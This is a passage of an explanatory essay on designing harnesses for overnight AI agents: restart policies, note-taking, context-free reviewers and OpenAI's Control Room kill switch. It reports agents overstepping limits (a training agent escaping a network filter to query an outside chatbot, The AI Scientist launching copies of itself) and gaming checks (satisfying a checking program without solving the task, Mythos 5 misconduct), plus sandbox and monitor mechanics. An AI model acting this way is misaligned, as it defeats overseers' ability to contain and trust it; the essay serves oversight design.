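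During the run, the agent needs a test whose result would differ between a broken machine and its own mistake. For a coding agent, these are usually short:

- If a download fails, fetch a different package from the same approved server.
- If a command returns nothing, run a trivial one in the same terminal.
- Before moving files into a new folder, list the folder to confirm that it exists.

The last of these would probably have saved Anuraag Gupta's files. The evidence for such checks comes mostly from short tasks. In Sethi and colleagues' experiment, making the model label each tool result "OK" or "FAILED" removed most of its misleading answers. No comparable experiment covers runs of many hours. In June 2026, though, two simple commands persuaded the Village's Gemini that nobody was blocking its network.

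The agent should write down what each possible result would mean before seeing it, because Gemini had earlier treated a successful search as proof of a cleverer blockade. Nijkamp and colleagues used a similar method on a slow training job. Three worker sessions had ended at 958 seconds per step without finding the reason. The supervising model then wrote six ranked explanations, each with a prediction, and gave one worker new directions every 30 minutes as the measurements came in. The time fell to 180 seconds per step within a single session. The three failed sessions make luck a less likely explanation, but this is one problem with no proper control.

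### Starting again with notes that the agent can check

If an agent is copying its own earlier output, starting a fresh session removes that output from the context, while giving more advice leaves it there. Clearing the history helped in Luo and colleagues' tests. Notes are useful when they replace a history that the agent can no longer trust or fit into its context, but Khanal and colleagues found that they weren't useful when added to the existing history.

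A restart fails if the notes carry the same mistake forward. A note such as "The package server is broken" gives the next session nothing to check. A more useful note would be "At 23:40 the server refused to supply package X; I have not tried another package", which records what happened and suggests what to do next. In Nijkamp and colleagues' harness, the supervising model read its checkpoint first, then a person's past decisions, the plan and a list of open questions. It also kept a running journal, which took precedence over the checkpoint if it had a newer entry. The model could read at most 40 lines of any log, so that raw output didn't fill its context again.

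How often should a harness restart a stuck job? Suppose one job in ten is impossible, and that an agent with a feasible job gets stuck on 20 percent of independent attempts. After *m* failed attempts, the probability that the job is impossible is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ᵐ)

| Failed attempts | Chance that the job is impossible | Chance that the next attempt works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 51% |
| 2 | 74% | 21% |
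| 3 | 93% | 5% |

On these invented but plausible numbers, the first restart is clearly worthwhile, the second may be, and a third is mostly a waste. If the sessions all read the same note and it contains a false claim, the attempts aren't independent, and further restarts are worth even less.

### A reviewer without the history

A second agent can supply the test that the first one missed. It does this best if it hasn't seen the first agent's account, since Anthropic's monitor caught far more of Mythos 5's misconduct when it read the run without the model's reasoning. The reviewer in Nijkamp and colleagues' system starts with no conversation history and reads only the plan and the evidence. In 30 reviews over ten days, it made seven critical findings. One was that an agent could satisfy the checking program without solving the task. Another was that a planned stopping rule would have compared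 an experiment with a temporary dip in its control, so the agent rewrote the rule before recording a result.

These counts leave out what the reviewer missed, so they can't show how reliable the reviewer is. The same system reserved certain decisions for a person. Work that failed review went back with feedback, and if it failed again, it went to a more capable model and eventually to that person. There were 25 escalations in the ten days, or two to three a day, which is a manageable load.

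An agent running overnight may have nobody to ask, in which case it has to stop and wait. Waiting uses little compute if the harness suspends the model instead of prompting it for another message.

### When the agent has to be stopped from outside

All these remedies can fail, so a run's permissions, rather than the agent's judgement, should limit the harm it can do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes frontier training with no live internet access, inside sandboxes, virtual machines and a network boundary around the whole cluster. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out, which tests whether the barriers hold against them. Someone must also be able to end a run that has already got past them.

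Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in the network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI paused work with its most capable models and decided not to resume training the one in this run.

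The switch was only part of the problem. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as admitting "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". OpenAI had already promised in August to halt any process if staff couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The September run lasted about five times that long, so either this rule didn't cover it or the rule failed.

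In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can stop a research job within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job has an ID, and before producing more output, the system that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. To stop the job, a monitor or a person marks its ID as terminated. The delay comes from stored authorisations, which take up to 35 seconds to expire. Stopping a job doesn't depend on the job's own code, which matters because researchers change that code all the time. If Control Room goes down, every request fails, so an outage stops research instead of removing the safeguard.

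The 35 seconds run from the order to stop, while the two and a half hours run from the alert, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Counting from the agent's first successful query gives a fairer comparison:

| | Time online |
|---|---|
| What happened in September | About 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Same alert, staff undecided for 30 minutes, then Control Room | About 43 minutes |
| Same alert, which triggers Control Room automatically | Under 13 minutes |

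Most of the possible saving comes from deciding quickly to stop the run. Even in the best case, the agent would have been online for 12 minutes before anyone knew. Cutting off a model's output doesn't end programs it has already started, such as the copies of itself that The AI Scientist launched. To end those, the operator also has to shut down the machine.

Restarting after a containment failure requires more care than restarting a stuck job. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. This was slower than the two-day repair in early July.

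### A policy for an overnight coding agent

Suppose a developer leaves an agent at 22:00 to upgrade a library and get a project's tests passing, and will be back at 07:00. The policy below follows from the evidence above, but nobody has tested its parts together. The numbers are starting points to adjust after a few weeks of real runs.

The agent works on a copy of the project, with no production passwords and no network connection except to an approved package server. Before the run, the harness checks that both restrictions hold and states them in the instructions, along with the rule to stop and report if something is missing. The agent's changes cannot reach the main project until the developer approves them.

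Each session is limited to 80 steps, and the whole job is limited to five sessions and $40 and must stop by 06:00. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and resends the session's earlier steps, five full sessions send about 17 million tokens, including notes. At an assumed $2 per million, that costs $34, not counting output tokens. A session that reaches 80 steps while still making progress hands its notes to the next one, and this doesn't count as a restart.

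**Triggers.** The harness checks for these after every step:

| Trigger | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical calls with identical results | A loop or a temporary fault | Wait five minutes, allow one retry, then end the session |
| 40 steps without a changed file or a new test result | Rereading, or no idea how to proceed | End the session |
| A report that a tool or the network is broken | A misread result, or a real fault | Run a prepared test from outside the agent's terminal and return the result |
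| A report that the job is blocked or impossible | Missing access, or a bad request | Check that the report includes evidence, then end the run |
| An attempt to get past the sandbox | Misjudged permission, or worse | Halt the model and freeze the machine at once |

The first two rules will sometimes stop a healthy session, which costs little because the files survive and another session can continue.

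Before a session closes, the agent writes down what it finished, the last command that failed, its exact output and what the agent would need to continue. If the agent can't write this note, the harness saves the last 40 lines of the log instead. The harness accepts an honest "blocked" as a result and never responds by prompting the agent to continue.

**Restart.** The harness may restart a stuck job twice. Each new session gets the original request, the current files, a fresh test run and the notes, but none of the old conversation. The agent must repeat the relevant check before relying on any note about a fault. After a third failure, the job stops until morning. If the agent tried to get past the sandbox, only a person may restart the job, and only after finding out what led to the attempt.

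Here is how the policy might handle a missing package. At 23:40, the package server refuses a request. The agent tries twice more and gets the same refusal, so the harness waits five minutes and allows one retry, which also fails. The agent reports that the server is broken. The harness then successfully fetches a different package from the same server and tells the agent. The agent checks the server's package list, finds that the package it needs isn't there, and reports that the job is blocked, naming the package. The run ends before midnight. The developer loses a night's work on the upgrade, adds the package at 07:00 and starts the job again.
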